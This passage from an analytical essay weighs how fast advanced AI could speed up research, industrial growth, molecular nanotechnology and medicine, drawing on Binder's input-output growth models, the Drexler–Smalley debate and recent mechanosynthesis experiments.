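The accuracy of simulations also depends on how well people understand what they are simulating. The National Ignition Facility's computer models were wrong about how evenly its pellets would implode, which delayed ignition by years. Genewein and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligence could simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every experiment, though bridges and electric motors are much easier to simulate.

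Faster thinking could even make some waits longer. Blekhman mentions that shared laboratory facilities already have waiting lists. If AI gave every biologist a hundred good ideas a week, those lists would grow until someone built more laboratories.

### How to measure the share of thinking

The 60% in the example is an illustration, but researchers could replace it with real figures from the records of finished projects. For each week, they could note whether the team was waiting for an idea or for something else, such as a test result, a delivery or a permit. The useful measure is the longest chain of steps that had to follow one another. Total working hours would be misleading, because people often think while an experiment runs. If a team has a good idea in March but cannot use it until a test ends in June, having the idea in January saves no time.

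A controlled trial would give more direct evidence. Experimenters could give a strong AI to some laboratories and not to others with similar projects, then compare how long the projects take. If *r* is the new duration divided by the old, then

*f* = (1 − *r*)/(1 − 1/*s*)

For example, if the laboratories with AI finish in 70% of the usual time and their thinking is ten times faster, *f* is about one third. This assumes that the time spent waiting has not changed, so the experimenters would also have to record how many tests each laboratory ran and how long the tests took. Otherwise they might mistake less waiting for a larger share of thinking.

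Trammell proposes a test of how well AI agents can divide up research. Increasingly large groups of agents would spend a fixed period on the same problem, such as making a small language model more efficient to train, and the experimenters would see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows that large groups can do useful work in mathematics. But a single run with 10,000 agents cannot show whether 1,000 would have taken ten times as long or hardly any longer.

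Narayanan told Cotra that it would be evidence against his speed limits if AI learned to handle open-ended tasks by training on games, or if somebody built truly convincing simulations. For physical technologies, a comparable test is how often AI designs work the first time someone builds them. Researchers made one material from a MatterGen design, and it came fairly close to its target, which is encouraging but is only one case. Laboratories could publish the success rate for hundreds of such designs each year. If the rate rises steadily as AI improves, engineers should need fewer rounds of testing, and the 12 years of waiting in the example would be too pessimistic.

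## Estimating how fast automated industry could build

An AI still needs mines, power plants and factories to build a machine, however quickly it designs one. Faster research does little to shorten construction time, which depends on how fast industry can grow. The physicist Damon Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if machines did all the work, the physical output of an economy like that of the United States could double about once a year, instead of taking decades as it does now.

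### From a table of purchases to a growth rate

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other industry. One entry might give the electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

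Human labour is the one important input that no industry can make. Extra factories are of little use without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace the workers. The economy can then make everything it needs, including the robots and computers, and use each year's output to add capacity for the next.

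The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) contains the full calculation, which uses 398 industries. Its central equation is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry and *g* is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the materials and services that production uses up, *D* the equipment that wears out, and *K* the stock of buildings and machines that production requires. The calculation sets aside no output for consumers. A computer then finds the mix of industries that can keep growing at the highest rate.

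With only one industry, the equation becomes *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*k*. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment, and requires 60 cents' worth of buildings and machines. Then *g* is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67 a year, and output doubles in just over a year. These numbers are made up, but they show that the doubling time can be this short because a factory that makes machines can produce its own value in new machines fairly quickly.

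The next table adds Binder's assumptions one at a time, so each row includes the assumptions from the rows above it. The doubling times, in years, follow from his growth rates.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
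| New buildings and equipment take time to start working | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume roughly half of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots makes little difference because it would be low compared with the value of their work. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Binder states that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but in his series the same increase lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, even with plants running day and night.

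The row on delays assumes that a building's materials go unused for six months on average, which corresponds to about a year of construction because builders add the materials gradually. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

The essay also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That figure seems to leave out construction delays, since the series gives more than two years when it includes both the delays and the lower reinvestment. Two years is therefore a better summary of Binder's numbers than one, unless the machines' owners reinvest nearly everything. He expects competition to push companies and countries toward that level of reinvestment.

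He also thinks the whole calculation is conservative, because it keeps production methods designed around people. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that output could double every four to eight months with methods that industry uses now or used in the past. For example, automated companies would not need offices and could return to 1947 steelmaking methods, which took more workers but less machinery.

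Delays slow growth proportionally more when the economy is growing faster. If an economy would grow at rate *r* without delay, and new equipment takes *L* years to start working, it grows at the rate *g* that satisfies *g* = *re*^(−*gL*). A half-year delay lengthens a 14-month doubling time by about a quarter, to 17 or 18 months, and a four-month doubling time to about seven months.

### The slow start from today's economy

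All these figures are for an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output now but would make up 17% in that mix, and construction would rise from 5% to 20%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out the quickest route from today's mix to that one without reducing anyone's consumption.

Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity takes about four years to double and about two more to double again, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. With less saving and slower construction, the first doubling could take nearly seven years. Even that would be much faster than the growth now forecast. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% this year, a rate that would double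 the world's electricity use in about 20 years.

The slow start in Binder's model is a problem for the timetable of *AI 2027*. In that scenario's race ending, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about half a year after AI surpasses human genius in every field. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation, which implies production of roughly a million a month. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. A million a month is therefore a reasonable guess at what industry could eventually produce, but *AI 2027* reaches that rate about eight times faster than Binder's model. Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that Binder holds technology constant, while the AI in their scenario keeps improving it. To close the gap, the AI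 would have to make very large improvements and put them into practice within months.

The starting point matters a lot. Suppose fully automated factories produce the equivalent of 0.1% of today's economic output. Ten doublings would multiply that by 1,024, to slightly more than all of today's output. That would take ten years if each doubling takes one year, and 22 years if each takes 2.2. After five doublings, the factories would still produce only 3.2% of today's output, so national statistics might show little sign of them halfway through.

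Investment from the rest of the economy would shorten the early stages. In a simplified version of Binder's model, the automated sector starts from nothing but receives a fixed share of national output every year. Total output doubles after about 12 years if that share is 0.1%, and after about five years if it is 13%, which is about what Americans now invest in buildings, equipment and housing.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

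Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had already estimated robot growth by rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through their phones and advising them. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. In the last stage, nanotechnology drives growth, because very small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones.

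They think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, better management would triple the output of firms, and twice as many people would do manual work. The tripling looks too high. They assume AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best. Using research on American factories, Binder attributes only about a third of the measured productivity gap to things AI could plausibly fix. Much of the rest comes from location, pricing and measurement errors.

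For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year. One of their methods compares the value American manufacturers produced in 2022 with the value of their buildings and equipment. Their note gives these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts manufacturing output at $2,684.5 billion that year. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces official data, lists $2,810 billion of buildings and equipment for makers of nondurable goods (such as food and chemicals) alone.

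The slip does not affect their result, which depends only on the ratio. At that ratio, manufacturers take about two years to produce as much value as they own. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because robots could work at night and AI could run the factories better.

Their second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would do so in about five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories in weeks, at great expense, so they again settle on a doubling time of about a year. At the end of their appendix, however, they suggest "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

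The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because Forethought thanks him for suggesting the first method. The second method is more independent, but it needed larger corrections.

### How quickly an energy supply can replace itself

Binder has also looked for a limit that better factories could not overcome. The energy payback time of a power system is how long it takes to generate as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow at a rate above one divided by the payback time, even if nothing else limits its growth. Its shortest possible doubling time is therefore about 0.69 times the payback time.

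Binder estimates that the power industry would have a payback time of about 1.6 years in an American economy that ran on electricity from today's solar farms. Output would then take at least 13 months or so to double, and other industries would slow growth further.

Most of a modern solar panel is there to make it last 25 years outdoors. A fast-growing economy could use panels that last only a year, since they would be a tiny fraction of the total by the time they failed. Binder describes a system in which machines unroll thin plastic solar film across the ground, with iron-based batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. Within about ten days, it would generate as much energy as it took to make. He estimates that such a power supply could double in roughly two to four weeks, including the time added by factories and delays.

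That is an upper limit on speed rather than a forecast, and it allows for new technology. The film needs a type of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Robots and chips also have much longer supply chains than plastic film, so they could easily take longer to double than the power supply.

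### Known goods and new technologies

The yearly doubling, by contrast, involves no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. Binder's growing economy makes more of what American industry made in 2017, such as steel, excavators and transformers. Seven doublings would give 128 times as many of these goods but no new cures. A scenario that includes both rapid growth in known goods and the arrival of speculative technologies therefore needs separate evidence for each.

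Economic growth would still help new technologies develop and spread. A much larger economy could afford ten experimental fusion reactors at once, whereas governments now share the cost of one. Building ten at once would not help much, though, if each design depended on results from the one before. A larger economy could also turn a working prototype into a common product sooner.

Davidson and Hadshar's fastest growth rates, with doubling times of days or weeks, apply only after nanotechnology exists, so using them to argue that nanotechnology will arrive soon is circular.

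Even the slower estimate depends on machines that can do all industrial work, which nobody has built yet. Binder argues that the hardware mostly exists. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work under competent control, and AGI would make that control cheap. This makes capable robots plausible, but it does not resolve Lee's doubts about their reliability and repair.

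In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo (2026) comments that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, and Binder comes close to conceding it in his own series, where he writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be correct.

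Economists largely support the conditional claim. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if AI did no research. To estimate how likely that growth is, however, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of full automation by some date and the chance that governments and owners then let the growth happen. In 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* put the odds of automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

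### Objections and replies

Some tasks may remain manual. Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could move to the manual ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a good answer for the first four doublings, if the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs. After that, growth would depend on automating the remaining tasks.

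Past growth gives some reason to worry about those last tasks. Jones and Tonetti describe them as "weak links" that hold back total output. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even if machines had kept improving at their historical pace.

Scarce minerals are less of a problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder finds that having to use poorer ores would barely slow growth over the first several doublings. Building an economy four times as large would, however, use up most of the oil reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half, or closer to two years with delays and other costs. But the solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this was not nearly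 enough.

Chips may be a more serious problem. Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chip factories would slow growth, because they are extremely complex and take a long time to equip. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that his industry categories could hide a bottleneck. An input-output table shows how much an industry spends on chips, but not that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

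Readers also asked who would buy so much. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double at least three times before demand for ordinary goods ran short. Growth beyond that might depend on new luxuries, arms races or projects that only an AI or a very ambitious government would want.

Binder says slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years at worst, which he considers unimportant when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth will ever happen. But a delay of a few years is decisive for a scenario that allows two years between superhuman AI and cures for most diseases.

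His answer on regulation is that some government would always allow the robots. If one American state banned them, its neighbours would collect the profits, and a country that banned them would fall behind countries that allowed them. The history of nuclear power partly supports this argument, since South Korea kept building reactors and selling them abroad while Germany closed its own. But Germany kept to its choice through decades of planning and construction, so refusal can determine where and how soon an industry grows, even if it cannot stop the industry everywhere.

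### What data centres show about delay and refusal

Data centres are a useful test of how fast industry can build something that rich customers badly want. In November 2026 the IEA projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use in about five years, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Computing power will grow faster than electricity use, because new chips do more work with each unit of electricity.

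Besides money, construction is constrained by delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, according to the IEA. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Earlier in the year, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* described tight supplies of gas turbines and transformers, and planning systems overloaded with applications. Demand for this equipment will keep rising. By 2027 one rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

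Binder mostly leaves these delays out. When he estimates the fastest possible growth, he assumes that AGI removes all regulatory delays, and he ignores manufacturers' order backlogs because they reflect how long customers wait rather than how long a turbine takes to build. Ignoring the backlogs is reasonable in the long run, since automated factories could add capacity until the queues disappeared, but less so for the first few years, when waits for transformers would delay the factories themselves.

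Better management could remove some of the delay. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. The agency thinks better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them fairly soon. An AI could help plan those changes, but regulators and grid companies would still have to adopt them.

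Local opposition is harder to plan around. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. An automated economy that doubled every year or two would need far more land and power than data centres do now, and would presumably meet more of this opposition.

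Binder would expect the developers to build elsewhere. The votes cannot show whether he is right, because each town decided only for itself. Tracking the rejected projects would give better evidence, by showing how many go ahead elsewhere and how many years later.

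## A worked test: molecular nanotechnology

Epoch AI's method for forecasting what advanced AI could build has three steps: define the technology, describe the AI, and estimate the time or resources needed. The steps work equally well for nanotechnology, cures for most diseases and Dyson swarms. They also partly answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, forecasts that nanotechnology will arrive quickly must depend on some ability those AIs lack, which people can debate directly.

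### Defining the machine and the AI

"Nanotechnology" usually means something more ordinary than the machines in AI scenarios. Governments use the word for research on anything roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and some products of that research are already on sale. Many televisions contain quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow in precise colours, according to the National Academies' *Trends, Opportunities, and Emerging Use Cases* (2025). Manufacturers make these crystals with bulk chemistry, in which huge numbers of molecules collide at random.

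Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularized the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, used it to mean machines that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points. For this test, molecular nanotechnology counts as demonstrated once a single machine, following digital instructions, has placed molecules to make several kinds of product, including a working copy of itself.

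Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* sets much higher targets, which Open Philanthropy lists in its review. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory would assemble a one-kilogram object, or its own weight in new equipment, in under three hours. Small devices could work this fast because an arm a million times shorter than a human arm can make a million times as many strokes a second without its tip moving any faster. But a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation added two of them, the factory would need about 2.5 million billion devices to finish within three hours.

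Suppose the AI matches the best human experts in every relevant field, thinks 100 times faster and runs in millions of copies. It can direct people and robots in laboratories, but it has to start with today's instruments.

### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines were impossible. He thought a machine would need many tiny fingers to hold the atoms and control a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains their letters debating this.

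Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules, and the atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, also work without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and cannot make silicon or steel. Drexler said that conveyors and arms would replace the liquid, and that keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions.

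Smalley's last and best objection was that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but not the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that would work reliably would make up more than "a very, very short list".

Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. He probably won the one about water too. Chemists already grew diamond from hot gas. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he knew of no scientist who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. But he could not show that the list of reliable reactions was long, because nobody had tested the reactions he needed.

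A feasibility study requested by Congress reached much the same position. It appeared as *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a longer National Research Council report. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but they did not think anyone could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speeds that such machines would eventually achieve. They recommended funding experiments.

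### From sliding atoms to bonding them

The xenon atoms that IBM researchers arranged in 1989 barely stuck to the surface, so the researchers could slide them into place. A solid machine needs strong chemical bonds, and the builder has to make each one in the right place. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, using only mechanical force.

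Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the leading theorists of the Nanofactory Collaboration, wanted to build a factory out of diamond-like material. They used computers to design tools that would place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. In 2008 the physicist Philip Moriarty began trying to do this in his laboratory at Nottingham. After ten months his group had only a few blurred images of the diamond surface, and they switched to silicon. Researchers can often repair a microscope tip that has touched silicon by pressing it gently into the surface, but diamond is so hard that Moriarty's group had to move a damaged tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back.

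The best results so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, was operating by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to a scientist's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a 2025 paper by CBN Nano's researchers, describes tools that stand on silicon and carry a carbon atom with two hydrogens. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they could place pairs of carbon atoms where they wanted them.

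An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The Ottawa team turned this arrangement upside down. Their tool molecules stand up from a silicon surface like tiny tips, and a silicon chip with a flat end moves above them. The team builds on the chip. Each tool holds a pair of carbon atoms under a cap of iodine. To place a pair, the researchers:

1. remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves a reactive spot;
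2. knock the iodine off the tool with a voltage;
3. turn the voltage off and bring the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, until the carbon bonds to the chip;
4. pull the chip away, which breaks the bond between the carbon and the tool.

The team then moves to a fresh tool molecule and repeats the process, all in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269 °C). It placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, and also bonded new pairs onto earlier ones to make four-carbon chains. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), covers bare silicon and a second tool that removes atoms.

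| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Place a pair on a prepared spot | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Bond a third pair onto one of them | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Bond a fourth pair onto the other | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the second tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

The essay *Mechanosynthesis* argues that these results begin to answer the question behind the dispute with Smalley, which was whether machines can reliably control reactions by position outside water. They clearly can for a few reactions so far, mainly removing hydrogen or silicon and adding carbon pairs.

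Errors also add up quickly. If the four steps on prepared silicon are independent, all four succeed about 70% of the time. At 97% a step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about 5% of the time. Unless the machine could find and correct its mistakes, a product that takes a million steps would need an error rate below about one in 1.4 million per step to have an even chance of being perfect. The team has made a start on correction by removing a stray silicon atom after one faulty step.

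A factory also needs enormous numbers of devices working in parallel, and the Ottawa team uses each tool molecule once. The Nanofactory Collaboration sorts the unsolved problems into four groups: basic reactions, programmable assembly, parallel assembly, and the design of the machine's parts. The 2026 experiments deal with the first group and a little of the second.

### The route through proteins and DNA

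Drexler's original 1981 plan started with biology. Engineers would design proteins that hold reactive molecules in position, use those proteins to build stiffer machines, and then use those machines to build others that didn't need water.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For decades researchers struggled to work out which chain would fold into the shape they wanted. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most shapes accurately, and newer AI models design chains for a chosen shape. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported designed proteins that protected mice from snake toxins, and designed enzymes that split a common type of chemical bond. In 2022 the group had made protein rotors that fitted around protein axles but had no motor to drive them.

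DNA is easier to design because its four letters pair up predictably. In DNA origami, short strands fold a long strand into a planned shape. In 2018, researchers in Munich used this method to build an arm that swings in an electric field. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that poor stability and the difficulty of large-scale manufacturing still limit such structures.

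In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has removed the obstacle that held up his plan for 40 years. But he says the chain of further developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices to come. Nobody has used designed proteins to build even the next, stiffer generation. Richard Jones, another physicist whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones. Moriarty thought microscopes were the more promising route.

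### What has held it back

No known law of physics forbids a machine that meets the definition. The main obstacle has been that chemists did not know which reactions would work, in what order, or how reliably. Demand for a finished factory would be enormous, but there were few buyers for the intermediate products.

Lack of money made this worse. The United States appropriated about $21.8 billion for nanotechnology from 2000, when it launched its national programme, to 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*. Yet Open Philanthropy found no focused government effort on the molecular nanotechnology Drexler proposed. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. Drexler blamed slow progress on disagreement about whether the idea was feasible and how to pursue it, whereas Jones mostly blamed the difficulty of the science.

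The Ottawa company's record gives both of them some support. Steady funding from its owner and the Canadian government helped a great deal, and the company did what Moriarty's small group could not, though on silicon rather than diamond. But the work was still slow. Nine years passed between the purchase and the first published placements of carbon, and the May paper has 47 authors.

The forecasts placed molecular nanotechnology far too early. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on AI risk, guessed that it would arrive by 2010. He reported that Drexler had given a rough estimate of 2015 in 1995.

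### How much an AI could calculate in advance

Yudkowsky has since described a superintelligence that uses proteins to build its first nanomachines and then kills everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny diamond-like machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. A computational physicist who examined the idea in 2023 guessed that factories of the kind Drexler described were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all. He thought AI might speed up the calculations, but people would still have to prepare samples, maintain instruments and find out why experiments failed.

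Better calculations could replace many of those experiments, but exact ones take an impossible amount of computing even for small molecules. Electrons repel one another, so a chemist can't work out where each one goes independently of the others. An exact calculation has to consider every way of distributing all the electrons among the available states. With 10 electrons and 20 states there are 184,756 ways, and with 20 electrons and 40 states there are about 140 billion. Adamantane, the small carbon cage at the center of the Ottawa tools, has 76 electrons. Distributing them among 152 states gives about 4 × 10⁴⁴ ways.

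Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks the overall density of electrons instead of every arrangement of them. Its computing time typically rises with the cube of the system's size, so a system twice as large takes eight times as long to calculate. With a more accurate standard method, computing time rises with the seventh power of the size, and the same doubling makes the calculation take 128 times as long.

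The Ottawa experiments show why accurate calculations matter. When the chip pulls away, the carbon's bond to either the tool or the chip breaks, and the carbon stays on the other. In a simplified model, Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.20 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single bonds) for the bond to the tool and 5.14 for the bond to the chip. The difference is smaller than the usual error of such methods, and it slightly favors the carbon staying on the tool, whereas in the experiments it nearly always stayed on the chip. A fuller simulation of the moving parts did produce the observed result.

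An entrepreneur trying to build Drexler's machines concludes that no amount of intelligence could get the technology right on the first attempt, and that developing it will take years of laboratory work. One of his opponents estimated that 10,000 of the best engineers would have perhaps a 40% chance of success if they had a billion years to think, but limited computing power and no useful experiments. He argued that a superintelligence might do better.

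Optimists also point to living cells, which prove that molecular machines can copy themselves. Some bacteria do it in about 20 minutes, much faster than the factory in *Nanosystems*. Cells are strong evidence for machines that work in water and build what cells build, but weaker evidence for machines that make diamond or silicon. Evolution also took billions of years of trials to find its designs.

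The optimists have a better argument in the second Ottawa tool. Blue and colleagues replaced one germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond between the tool and its carbon pair. The calculated gap between the two competing bonds grew from 0.03 to 0.30 electronvolts, and the tool removed silicon in all 163 trials. An AI wouldn't have to predict every reaction exactly if it could find enough reactions with gaps that wide.

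AlphaFold also predicts how proteins fold without solving the quantum equations, but it was trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about 50 years. By comparison, the two Ottawa papers report only several hundred attempts at a handful of reactions. A superintelligence could choose better experiments than people do and learn more from each result, but it would probably still have to run many experiments before it had enough data to predict the results of the rest.

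### Three illustrative timetables

The table splits the work into thinking and waiting, and shows how long each would take at today's pace. Waiting covers making new tool molecules, preparing surfaces, running the microscopes and building better instruments. The AI thinks 100 times faster in every case. The figures are illustrative, and the split is a guess.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
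| Thinking at today's pace | 16 years | 36 years | 60 years |
| Waiting at today's pace | 4 years | 24 years | 60 years |
| AI shortens the waiting | 4 times | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Thinking with AI | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Waiting with AI | 1 year | 8 years | 40 years |
| **Total with AI** | **1.2 years** | **8.4 years** | **40.6 years** |

Without AI, the low case would take 20 years. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, told Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough with substantial investment and an agreed plan, and the low case doubles that. The middle case uses the physicist's 60 years, and the high case uses 120 years, twice as long.

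The amount of waiting affects the total most. In the middle case, replacing the assumed waiting with the low case's four years cuts the total from 8.4 years to 1.7, and using the high case's 60 years raises it to about 20. How far AI shortens the waiting has the second-largest effect, with totals ranging from about 6 to 16 years. Thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster would save only four months.

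Only the low case fits Cotra's "year or two". Its four years of waiting look optimistic because the Ottawa company needed nine years just to place carbon pairs, though it spent some of that time thinking. AI would have to make the waiting about 15 times shorter for the middle case to finish in two years. It might achieve part of this by running independent experiments in many laboratories at once. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that already manipulates single molecules.

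None of the three cases covers the possibility that Smalley was right about the short list of reactions. If too few reactions work reliably, this kind of machine will never copy itself, however much time the AI has.

### Laboratory results that would change the estimates

Several results would make the low case more believable:

- A machine completes 100 placements in a row, without human help, and does so in most attempts. That would take an error rate below about 0.7% a step.
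- Researchers build a solid block with atoms bonded in every direction, instead of short chains on a surface.
- AI designs tools for ten new reactions, and nine work as predicted the first time. This would be the best evidence that calculation can replace experiments.
- A machine reloads its own tools, or makes new ones.
- Designed proteins assemble a hard material that no living thing makes.

The high case would look more likely if success rates stayed near 90% for years, if each new reaction needed its own long search, or if the reactions worked only in extreme cold. The second Ottawa tool worked as well at 77 kelvin as at 4, which is slight evidence against the last of these.

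The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that someone watching the field closely would almost certainly see dangerous abilities coming, unless a secret project developed them. They were thinking of research at a human pace. In the low case, all of these results would have to appear within about 14 months, and an AI company working alone might not publish them.

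## A worked test: curing most diseases within a decade

Forecasts about medicine can start from much better data than forecasts about nanotechnology, because doctors already cure many diseases and companies have put thousands of drugs through trials, while nobody has built a molecular assembler. In October 2024, Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10 years.

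### The forecast and its conditions

Amodei's forecast period begins when "powerful AI" exists. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, can direct experiments, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. By the end of the period, he expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, and cure most mental illness. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more. He predicts only better treatment for heart disease and diabetes. He warns that the list "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

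Amodei mainly argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that these discoveries depend more on talent than on long experiments. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, but is very sceptical that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

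He also points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which he says would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. His figure for cancer, a 95% fall, would take about 148 years, longer than the century of progress he is counting on.

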